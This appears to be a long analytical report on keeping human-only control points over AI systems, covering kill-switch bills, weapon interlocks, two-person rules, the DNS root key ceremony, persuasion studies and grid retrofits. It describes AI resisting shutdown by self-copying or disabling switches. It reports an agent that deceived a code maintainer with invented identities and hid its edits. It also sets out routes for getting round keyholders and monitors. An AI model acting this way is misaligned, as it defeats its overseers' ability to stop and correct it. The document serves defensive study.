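An AI system might also resist shutdown by copying itself, hiding its motives or disabling the switch, and Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* reports that models have already tried all three. Even unsuccessful attempts are a reason to doubt any switch that the system can reach. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an op-ed against the House bill, opens with a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers. A shutdown command that needs a login would fail in that case, but a hand-operated breaker would still work.

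Other critics worry about the effects of a successful shutdown. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that businesses have built AI into so many of their operations that a sudden shutdown could cause serious economic harm, especially without clear standards for using it. This is a better argument for precise switches and advance planning than against having a switch at all, since a company that cannot work without one model is already vulnerable to ordinary outages.

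Supporters mostly make modest claims. Darren Guccione, who heads Keeper Security, concedes that a kill switch would not make AI secure, but thinks the requirement would set an emergency baseline for developers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has said that society will want to know about such switches and may eventually want rules for them. On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a kill-switch requirement two years earlier, told a panel of experts to consider one.

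The modest case is persuasive for systems that still run on their developer's own computers. On those computers, a shutdown command is faster and more precise than any power cut, and a law would make developers build it before they needed it. But a developer could probably comply with software alone, so neither bill would guarantee a control that only humans can operate.

OpenAI is moving further toward software-based shutdown. After the Hugging Face incident, it set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios, with an AI monitor watching other AI systems. Automation could stop an agent before a person had read the first alarm. But the shutdown would depend on a monitor that a capable agent might deceive or disable. If that happened, someone would have to cut the power at the racks.

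## Interlocks and two-person rules in weapons

A warhead must always work when the government orders its use, and it must never explode by accident or because one disloyal person wants it to. Weapon designers call these opposing demands "always/never". Some of the "never" safeguards are mechanical parts that react only to physical conditions, and others are rules that people have to follow.

### Fuzes that wait for two signs of a launch

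A fuze sets off the explosive in a shell, bomb or missile warhead. Munitions are dropped and shaken in transit, so the fuze has to arm in a real launch but not from rough handling. Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off accidentally, according to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a briefing on the history of US requirements. Second World War fuzes added a second, independent condition for arming.

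The US standard for fuzes, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each of which must prevent unintended arming by itself. A different physical condition of launch or flight must release each one. In an artillery shell, one feature can respond to the push of firing and another to the spin from the barrel's grooves. A shell that falls off a truck gets a jolt but hardly spins, so the second feature still prevents arming. Speed and acceleration would not count as separate conditions, because a single shove produces both. As with the channels of a reactor protection system, a second feature adds little if one fault can defeat both.

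Fuze engineers also care about how a fuze detects a launch. The *Fuze Safety Design Quiz*, a training exercise, describes a missile whose guidance processor signals to the fuze that an accelerometer has sensed the launch. The quiz rejects this signal as a valid condition for arming, partly because the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly. A faulty or reprogrammed guidance processor could signal a launch that never took place, whereas a spring and weight inside the fuze would have to be physically accelerated to meet the arming condition.

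This protection is weaker in fuzes with programmable logic, which are now more common. The standard's current edition, *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017, with a notice added in 2023), therefore treats software as part of the fuze if designers cannot isolate the safety features from it.

A fuze guards only against the warhead detonating too early. In July 1967, an electrical surge fired a rocket across the flight deck of the US aircraft carrier *Forrestal*. The warhead did not detonate, but the rocket ruptured an aircraft's fuel tank, and the fire and the bombs it set off killed 134 sailors. A fuze also does not protect against an unauthorized launch, because a missile accelerates in the same way whether an intruder or a commander launches it, and both safety features release.

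### Strong links and weak links

MIL-STD-1316 does not cover nuclear weapons, an exclusion stated in its previous edition, *MIL-STD-1316E*. Plummer and Greenwood's *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* traces the separate history of nuclear safety devices back to "separables", early bombs whose nuclear material stayed outside the weapon until somebody inserted it. Without its nuclear core, a bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion, whatever happened to its wiring. Where a crew member inserted the core by hand, that step was a human-only control point.

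In the late 1950s the US moved to sealed weapons, which could be readied sooner but always contained their nuclear material. Safety then depended on keeping electricity away from the detonators, and accidents showed how weak that protection could be. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. In a 1969 assessment, since declassified, Sandia engineer Parker Jones concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In 1966, another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs detonated on impact and scattered plutonium over several hundred acres.

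Sandia's engineers responded with strong links and weak links. They enclosed the parts needed for detonation in a barrier that keeps electricity out. Electricity can get through only by way of the strong links, which are switches that stay open until they receive a particular pattern of signals. One pattern indicates that a person intends to use the weapon, and another that the weapon is on the expected path. Engineers choose patterns that a short circuit or lightning strike is extremely unlikely to produce.

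A fire could eventually destroy the barrier and the strong links. The weak link is a part the weapon needs to detonate. Designers make it fail at a lower temperature than the strong links can survive, so that the weapon will already be unable to detonate when the barrier fails.

Sandia Lab News (2013) dates the first strong links to the 1960s and describes tiny mechanisms that workers assemble by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers. In 1977 the B61-5 bomb became the first weapon with the complete safety scheme, which Sandia used in all its later designs.

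Weaver, a systems engineer at Sandia, cites levels for these devices such as "one in one million" and "one in one billion" without underground weapon tests. Nobody could demonstrate even the first figure by trial, because that would take about 3 million realistic accidents without a detonation. The engineers argue from physics instead, for example from the temperature at which a material melts. This is a better basis than an untested assumption about software, but it still depends on the engineers having thought of every kind of accident and on each part matching its drawing.

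Strong links protect mainly against stray energy. Sandia National Laboratories distinguishes this from weapon security, which means denying adversaries access so that they cannot detonate the weapon without authorization. A strong link opens for the right signal regardless of who sent it. A valid order produces that signal by design, so strong links do not protect against a valid order given for a bad reason.

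### Codes, pairs of people and launch keys

Engineers call the prevention of unauthorized use "use control". *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) treats it as a separate discipline alongside safety and security. The best-known use control device is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents arming unless someone enters the correct codes. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe, where American guards were sometimes few and allied troops were nearby.

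A padlock leaves the decision to the worker on the spot, whereas with a coded lock, people on the spot cannot use the weapon until somebody elsewhere releases the code. The coded lock protects well against a rogue guard, but its code is information that a computer can store and a network can carry. An AI system that obtained the codes would still need people or machinery at the weapon, but the lock would no longer stop it.

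Code locks also depend on people keeping the codes secret. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that for years the Air Force set the launch code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the lock would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied using that code. If Blair was right, the locks provided almost no security even though the hardware worked.

The two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Much of the rule is procedure, which does not make the weapon physically harder to open if one person leaves. Hardware can enforce parts of the rule, for instance with two locks whose combinations different people know. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a privately run reference site, some coded locks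 require two different codes to be entered at nearly the same time.

The launch procedure for a Minuteman missile combines interlocks with a two-person rule. Two officers in an underground launch center each check that the order is authentic, then turn their launch switches together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another launch center normally has to send the command as well.

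| Safeguard | What the hardware enforces | What depends on people following a procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Fuze with two safety features | The munition stays safe until both physical conditions occur | Correct assembly and inspection |
| Strong and weak links | Stray electricity cannot reach the detonators | Control over who can send the correct signals |
| Coded lock | The weapon cannot be armed without the code | Keeping the code secret and choosing a good one |
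| Two-person rule during maintenance | Two locks, where fitted | Staying together and watching each other's work |
| Launch by two officers | Two switches that one person cannot turn alone | Checking the order independently |

Each officer can stop a launch from their center by refusing. But other crews in the same squadron can take over, because the designers wanted the missiles to remain usable if an attack destroyed some of the launch centers. A single refusal is therefore a much weaker veto than a padlock on a circuit's only breaker.

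### Valid orders and false warnings

The second officer guards against a colleague who would launch without an order. But both officers will probably obey a false order that passes every authenticity check, because they verify where an order came from and cannot investigate the reasons behind it. Two safety channels running the same faulty program can fail together in the same way.

The message also comes at the end of a chain in which satellites and radars detect a possible attack, computers process their readings, officers assess the result, and the president decides. On 9 November 1979, screens at the US warning center in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had entered the live system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made displays show incoming missiles again. Both times, officers compared the warning with other information and found no attack.

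These incidents are evidence for keeping people in the warning process, but only because those people had sensor readings that did not come from the failed computer. An officer who got all their information through one compromised system would have no independent readings to check it against. Neither incident involved an adversary trying to make the other sensors agree with the failed computer. An AI system would therefore be more likely to succeed by persuading or deceiving the people who hold the keys than by trying to turn the keys itself.

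### New hardware in the command system

Until recently, much of the US command system used very old equipment. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that one system for coordinating nuclear forces still ran on a 1970s computer with eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage in 2019.

A 1970s computer follows its program, and somebody who inserted a malicious disk could change what it did, so old equipment is not a human-only control point just because few people understand it. Replacing the disk with a memory chip does not connect the computer to anything. The larger change comes from new links, as the Air Force plans to replace the Minuteman missiles and their command equipment with a new system, Sentinel, and the Pentagon modernizes the networks that carry warnings and orders.

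There are good reasons for this. Spare parts for the old machines are scarce, and a network with several routes can deliver an order after an attack has destroyed one of them. But each additional computer between a sensor and the president, or between the president and a launch crew, adds a place where an intruder or a programming error could alter what people see. Two switches at the end of a fully digital chain can still be human-only control points, but the two officers turning them would be relying on what software told them.

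### Drones that finish without an operator

Small attack drones have lost human control points much faster than nuclear forces have. An operator normally watches video from the drone and steers it by radio. Enemy jammers block the commands by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, often near the end of the flight, when the drone is closest to them. Manufacturers have responded by letting the drone complete the attack by itself.

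Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes several stages of this change. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target after losing their data link, but a person piloted the drone until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their course after losing the signal and prioritize targets using onboard computer vision. The Russian V2U, deployed in February 2025, can find, choose and attack targets without an operator, according to Ukrainian intelligence.

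In each case the last human decision comes earlier. A person may approve the dive, or only a group of targets, or only the launch. The situation on the ground can change between that decision and the explosion. Once jamming cuts the link, the operator can no longer steer the drone or call off the attack, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the target.

Having a remote operator never ensured that only a human could control the drone, however, because an intruder who took over the control station could have sent the same radio commands. An onboard program prevents this attack, but it leaves the decision to software that somebody could alter before launch. Most of the steps that software cannot perform happen on the ground, where a person loads the explosive or removes a safety pin.

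How armies use these weapons depends on more than their technical ability. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can track targets and coordinate attacks as part of a group, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack, according to Just Security. If a software setting enforces that approval, a commander under pressure can remove the requirement with an update, without changing any hardware.

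The Pentagon wants many more unmanned weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and a memo of 30 November calls for initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). An unmanned vehicle is not necessarily autonomous, since an operator can steer it remotely. But a military with thousands of drones would struggle to give each one a pilot and a jam-proof radio link.

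### What the Pentagon's rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 edition also did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". Under that edition, developers had to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption.

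The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone that loses its link and flies on to the tank its operator selected is still semi-autonomous. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

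Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for carrying over the 2012 wording on human judgment without clarifying it. US diplomats had defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the situation. That argument is reasonable for a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, since no person could approve each shot in time. But the vague wording also means that the directive does not guarantee any particular human action.

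In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, discuss a memorandum that places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

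The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on. The two kill-switch bills in Congress would require developers to keep that ability for their advanced systems, so lawmakers would have to exempt military systems or decide which rule prevails. The White House has a serious reason for its requirement, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon during a war. But if military officers lost control of such a system, the developer could not stop it.

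Targeting doctrine is moving in the same direction. A revision approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine is about the future and the official described current practice.

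Congress may set firmer limits. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep human authority over lethal force. The House passed its own version of the bill on 22 July, a week after the Senate failed to open debate, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

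### Promises about nuclear weapons

The rules on nuclear weapons are more specific. In the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision also covers the validation of messages from commanders, but it is a statement of policy and does not specify a device or a penalty.

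An executive rule from October 2024 went further by barring agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" matters because a false warning could do damage before anyone touched a launch switch. The rule was part of the guidance accompanying National Security Memorandum 25, and NSPM-11, issued in June, rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 also ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, either of which could restore the ban. The statute remains in force because a president cannot repeal it by memorandum.

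In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a political commitment with no inspections, and it would be hard to verify even with them. Inspectors could count launch switches and watch two officers turn them, but they could not easily tell how much of the warning and advice behind an order came from an AI system. Neither government is likely to let the other examine that software.

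## How the people at the controls could be persuaded, deceived, hired or replaced

Missile crews work under a two-person rule, and some civil organizations protect their most sensitive actions in a similar way. In-person authorization allows an action only after identified people have come to the place where it happens. The procedure usually combines an identity check at the door, at least two keyholders, a witness and a written record. An AI system could then cause the action only by working through these people or replacing them with a machine.

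### The signing ceremony for the internet's root key

A well-documented civil example is the protection of the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has forged an entry. Each level of the directory authenticates the keys of the level below, starting from a single root key. Anyone who could use the private half of that key could make forged entries pass the check.

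The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the private key in hardware security modules, which are sealed, have no network connection and sign data without releasing the key. Slides by Ondřej Filip, of the Czech domain registry, describe four ceremonies a year, alternating between sites in Virginia and California. At each ceremony, IANA normally signs the working keys that the company Verisign will use for the root's daily signatures in a coming quarter.

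IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists who has to attend. In simplified form, the ceremony runs like this:

1. Staff check the visitors' identities and escort them to the ceremony room, where nobody may be alone.
2. Two safe controllers open two safes. One contains the signing devices and the other the smart cards that activate them, in locked deposit boxes.
3. At least three of seven "cryptographic officers", volunteers from outside IANA's staff, unlock their boxes. Each has brought a metal key from home, as IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* explains. Three cards activate a device.
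4. An administrator follows a script, and an internal witness records every deviation from it.
5. Verisign's representative confirms that the file awaiting signature is the one Verisign sent, and the device signs it.

An outside auditor attends IANA's root KSK ceremony, and cameras film the room. IANA broadcasts the ceremony live and posts the audit footage, as it did for *Root KSK Ceremony 56* in February 2025.

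| Attempted fraud | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| A forged email or video call orders a signature | Nobody can activate the device from outside the room |
| An impostor arrives in an officer's name | The identity check, and the key the real officer has at home |
| A thief steals one officer's key | The need for two more officers and both safe controllers |
| An employee tries to sign something alone | The ban on being alone in the room |
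| Someone swaps the file | Verisign's comparison with its own copy |
| Participants hide a deviation afterwards | The witness's record and the footage |

Requiring three of the seven officers makes corruption much harder. If an adversary had a 5% chance of winning over any one officer, independently of the others, the chance of winning over at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, but the chance of winning over at least three would be about 0.4%. An adversary who wanted to block ceremonies would have to keep five officers away.

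The calculation fails if one false story can convince everybody, just as it fails for safety channels that share the same software. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* gives the example of seven cardholders who all rely on the same mistaken script. If the story had a 5% chance of convincing all of them at once, the adversary's chance of success would be back at 5%.

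### Persuasion

The strongest evidence that AI systems can out-argue people comes from the University of Oxford and AISI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

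The table gives the average change in points, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

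The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

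The study's participants were giving an opinion they were free to change, or spending a pound they had just received. A keyholder who opens a safe for a stranger, by contrast, breaks a rule in front of a colleague who has to agree, and may lose a job or go to prison. The study therefore supports the view that AI would be better than most people at manipulating others by text, but it does not estimate how often a trained operator would give in.

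The study's most reassuring result, that the AI's effect faded, doesn't help much here either. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months. An operator can close a breaker in a moment, so they would need to be convinced only briefly. The fading matters more for a slow campaign to get managers to relax the rules, but an AI system could repeat its arguments in that case.

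Given the result on volume, a site could accept requests only on a short standard form, with time to consider them and no open-ended chat. This simple precaution would probably remove much of the AI's advantage over people, though even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a coached champion.

### False identities

An AI system has already tried to deceive a real gatekeeper. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which AISI ran a challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

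In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and invented several identities to press one of them for approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that several cases had come close to success and that human vigilance had made the difference.

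AISI had switched off the developers' filters and given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve by legitimate means. AISI cannot be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and one refusal is weak evidence of how another maintainer would respond. The agent's method is still informative, because nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

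The maintainer could judge the code by reading it, regardless of who recommended it, but an operator told by telephone that a line is clear of workers has no such evidence to check. The invented supporters also showed that counting approvals is a weak safeguard, because several accounts run by one agent provide no more confirmation than a single account. None of those supporters could have shown identification in person.

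Fraudsters have defeated checks by video call, which are more demanding than checks by text message. In early 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud but joined a video call in which the officer and several colleagues all appeared as fakes, and then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million. The employee was right to be suspicious and to check further, but the fraudsters had set up the call. Speaking to a colleague in person or calling a number already on file would probably have exposed them. People carried out this fraud with AI tools, so it is evidence about the checks, not about what an AI system would do on its own.

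### Paid helpers

An AI system that cannot deceive the staff might pay someone else to go to the site. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets software post jobs for people and hold the payment until someone approves the work. It advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles, but its front page does not give the number of completed jobs.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 jobs publicly listed on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through software channels, although a person may have been behind any of them. The site marked 37 jobs as completed, but 35 of those had no worker recorded, so only two look like finished work. The jobs offered 12,049 worker slots in total. The study counted 295 fills, which seems to refer to slots and would mean that about 2% were filled. Most of those fills were for social media campaigns.

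Journalists had similar experiences. A WIRED reporter offered himself at $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. Futurism reported that the usual job soon became holding a sign in public, and these signs mostly advertise RentAHuman or an AI company. The site therefore produced far more publicity than physical work in its first weeks. The figures are eight months old, and a new count could differ.

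Stronger evidence comes from a San Francisco shop that the company Andon Labs leased for three years and gave to an AI agent called Luna, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Luna hired two full-time workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Axios's *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves. At a café run by the same company, an agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

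These people work at an AI system's direction, but Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay, and the work is ordinary and lawful. The case shows that an agent can manage recruitment when a company backs it, but not that an agent could get a stranger to break into a substation.

The more worrying helper is a legitimate contractor with a false work order. Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers on the job-posting site see a task but not its purpose, and that the site labeled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including every one that used a software channel. An electrician sent to "restore" a disconnected feeder might likewise not know that the request was fraudulent. The facility's defense is to check the order with its own staff and issue its own keys, so that being hired is never enough to get in.

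### Robots at the switch

Robots could remove an AI system's need for a human helper. Workers already use motorized units to rack circuit breakers (move them into or out of their connected position) from outside the room, because a fault during racking can cause an explosion. A person normally brings the unit in, attaches it and takes it away. If someone leaves it attached and connected to a network, the breaker is no longer protected by the need for a person to rack it by hand.

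Most mobile robots on the grid inspect equipment. National Grid has used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in a Massachusetts converter hall that people cannot enter while it is live. Chinese grid companies report that some robots also operate equipment, by pressing buttons, turning selectors and racking breakers in indoor switchgear rooms. In data centers, Novva has used Spot for patrols in Utah, and Alibaba has described a robot that replaces failed hard drives. These accounts come mainly from owners and manufacturers, who have reason to publicize successes and rarely publish failure rates.

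The robots do best in tidy rooms with standard panels, on tasks that engineers have prepared. There is much less public evidence that they can free a seized disconnect, find an undocumented jumper, connect grounds to a line in a storm or replace a damaged transformer without help. Those jobs require force, improvisation and a variety of tools. Simple service work is still awkward for robots too. Lukas Petersson, who heads Andon Labs, joked that the café needs baristas because his company had found no software interface for a coffee maker.

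When deciding how to secure robots near manual controls, the easy tasks matter most. Turning a selector from LOCAL to REMOTE takes a second and could let network commands operate the breaker. A wheeled robot with a suitable gripper, parked in the switchgear room, therefore makes a hand-operated selector remotely operable without any change to the wiring. Owners could use patrol robots without arms, or lock robots with arms outside the room with their batteries removed. A padlock on the selector would also help, as long as the robot cannot get the key.

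### Presence, an independent check and the cost of delay

The main defense against impersonation is a rule that staff may go to the equipment in response to a remote message but may never operate it on that message alone, whatever the sender's rank or the urgency. Before operating it, they need confirmation on site from something the sender does not control, such as a voltmeter on the line or a colleague who has inspected the other end.

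A rule requiring two people to be physically present would have stopped the Arup transfers, because people on a video call would not have counted. It also makes persuasion harder, since the second person has to be convinced separately. The rule is weaker when both people rely on the same false instrument reading, and it does little against two insiders who have agreed to cheat. A robot could satisfy the rule unless someone has to verify that both are human.

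Current practice on power grids is looser. US rules require the recipient of a spoken operating instruction to repeat it back, which catches a misheard breaker number but not a cloned voice. Operators rely on such instructions because the whole grid is visible from a control center but not from a substation.

Sending workers in pairs instead of alone would slow the response to a blackout. Suppose 200 unattended substations each need an hour of driving and work, and the utility has 20 qualified people. They would finish in 10 hours working alone, or 20 hours in pairs. The batteries that power a substation's relays and breaker coils often last about eight hours without charging. By then, people working alone would have reached 160 substations, compared with 80 for pairs.

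IANA has had to depart from its own procedure. In February 2020, a safe's lock failed and delayed a ceremony for days. Two months later, the pandemic kept officers from traveling, so some sent their keys by courier and watched over video while staff stood in for them. IANA signed nine months of working keys instead of the usual three so it would need fewer ceremonies. This worked because the ceremony normally has weeks to spare and IANA could explain the change publicly beforehand. A utility in a blackout doesn't have weeks to spare or the chance to explain a change in advance.

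An impostor would also ask for an emergency exception, and an AI system with access to the grid could cause the emergency. One compromise is to keep sealed paper lists of one-time codes at each substation and in the control center, so that a worker could check a radio order without waiting for a second person. The codes would show only that the sender had the list, so they would not help if someone had deceived the control center or photographed the pages.

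Another compromise is to let one person on site shut equipment down but require two to start it. That suits a data center or an overheating boiler. At a waterworks, where the pumps have to keep running, the second person would have to be there before anyone shut them down.

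## How digital retrofits and remote operation remove control points

Requiring two people at a breaker achieves little if the breaker also closes on a command from a distant control room. Owners of power plants and grids have been making more equipment remotely operable for decades, mostly because old parts wear out, spares become hard to find and staff are expensive. Some replace mechanical or analog devices with digital ones. Others keep the device but add a motor and a network link, so they no longer need anyone on site.

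The table compares four replacements.

| Equipment | Old path | New path | What people on site lose | What they can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine overspeed trip | A bolt in the shaft strikes a lever | Speed sensors, a program and solenoid valves | A speed limit that only a tool can change | A hand trip lever at the turbine |
| Reactor protection | Relays and analog circuits | A digital platform | Push buttons that start emergency pumps without software | Wired scram buttons |
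| Substation trip signal | A copper wire from relay to breaker | A message over optical fiber | A switch in the control building that visibly cuts the trip wire | The breaker's mechanical trip button |
| Small circuit breaker | Heat or a magnet releases a spring | Semiconductors that a program controls | Automatic protection that no program can disable | Isolating contacts with a handle |

### Turbine trips that count pulses

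An electronic overspeed trip measures speed with a toothed wheel on the turbine's shaft. Each tooth produces a pulse as it passes a sensor, so

speed in rpm = pulses per second × 60 ÷ number of teeth

A 60-tooth wheel on a turbine's shaft produces 3,000 pulses a second at the normal speed of 3,000 rpm. If the limit is 110%, a channel signals a trip at 3,300 pulses a second. Designers usually install three channels, and the steam valves shut when two of them signal a trip.

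This arrangement can be much more reliable than a single bolt. If each channel fails independently on 1 demand in 100, the probability that at least two fail on the same demand is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 1 in 3,400. One faulty sensor can't shut the plant down by itself. Technicians can test a channel with simulated pulses, without speeding up the turbine.

But the three channels often run the same program, and each stores its limit as a number in memory. Someone who changed 3,300 to 4,500 in all three would remove the protection without going near the turbine.

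Owners can avoid this by keeping the bolt as a second trip set slightly above the electronic limit. They can also keep the hand lever that shuts the steam valves. Some retrofits replace the lever with electrical push buttons. These buttons still pass the test for a human-only control point if they cut the current to the solenoid valves directly, but not if they only send a signal to the program.

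### Limerick's new protection system

Limerick, a Pennsylvania plant with two boiling water reactors, is the first operating US nuclear plant with permission to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one, according to NRC (2026). Its owner, Constellation, applied in September 2022, and the NRC approved the change on 2 January 2026.

The safety evaluation in NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) shows that the scram buttons remain as manual controls because their wires bypass the new system's software. Operators can use them to shut the reactor down whatever the software is doing.

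The other manual controls depend more on software. In the old design, push buttons start the emergency core spray pumps and their diesel generators. In the new design, an operator normally selects the command on a screen and confirms it with a separate switch beside the screen. The switch has its own wire, but that wire leads to the same computers that process the screen's command. The switch therefore has the same weakness as the pump's first stop button, and the NRC staff did not count it as independent of the digital system.

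Operators have two other ways to start the equipment: a backup protection system on a different digital platform, and push buttons on the modules that drive individual pumps and valves. The buttons work without the main platform's software but are outside the control room.

These modules also receive commands from both the main system and the backup, and each one selects which system's command a pump or valve follows. The NRC staff warned that if all the modules failed together, nobody in the control room could operate the emergency pumps and valves through any of the plant's digital systems.

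Each module contains a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure with code. Constellation argued that testing gave reasonable assurance that the chip had no hidden design defect. But the NRC staff found that some functions could not be tested in simulation and that nobody had tested the finished chip against unexpected inputs. The staff approved the design anyway because the testing had made a shared failure much less likely, the system would alert operators to failed modules, and operators had other ways to respond, including actions outside the control room.

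The approval therefore depends partly on people being able to reach equipment in the plant. The approval also concerns accidental defects. Altering these chips remotely would probably be harder than altering an ordinary program, but a corrupted design file at the supplier could end up in every module.

The retrofitted system checks itself almost continuously, so the NRC dropped requirements for many manual tests, though technicians must still calibrate the sensors. The NRC also let Constellation move the manual scram, the plant's clearest human-only control point, out of the license's technical specifications and into a document that the company controls. Constellation will keep testing the scram buttons under its quality assurance program, but the license no longer sets the terms for those tests.

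### What the owner gains

*I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024), a presentation by a Constellation engineer, gives illustrative figures for the business case. The retrofit would save more than $4 million a year and free 8 to 12 full-time positions, at a capital cost of $70 million to $120 million for both reactors.

At $4 million a year, those savings alone would take roughly 17 to 30 years to cover the cost. Schumacher gives a payback period of 12 to 15 years, so the calculation must include other benefits. One he lists is avoiding the rising cost of parts for the old equipment. The project's cost has since reached $167 million, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*, although that figure may cover more work. Unit 1's license expires in 2044, which suggests spare parts matter at least as much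 to the decision as labor.

It is unclear whether the new system is in service. Constellation's *Supplement to License Amendment Request to Revise the Licensing and Design Basis* (2024) scheduled the first installation for 2026 at Unit 1. Unit 1 completed a refueling outage this spring, but Constellation's announcement (2026) mentions cooling tower and generator work and not the protection system. The company expects the unit to run for 24 months before its next outage, so if the system was not installed this spring, the next opportunity would come in 2028.

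### Trip signals over fiber

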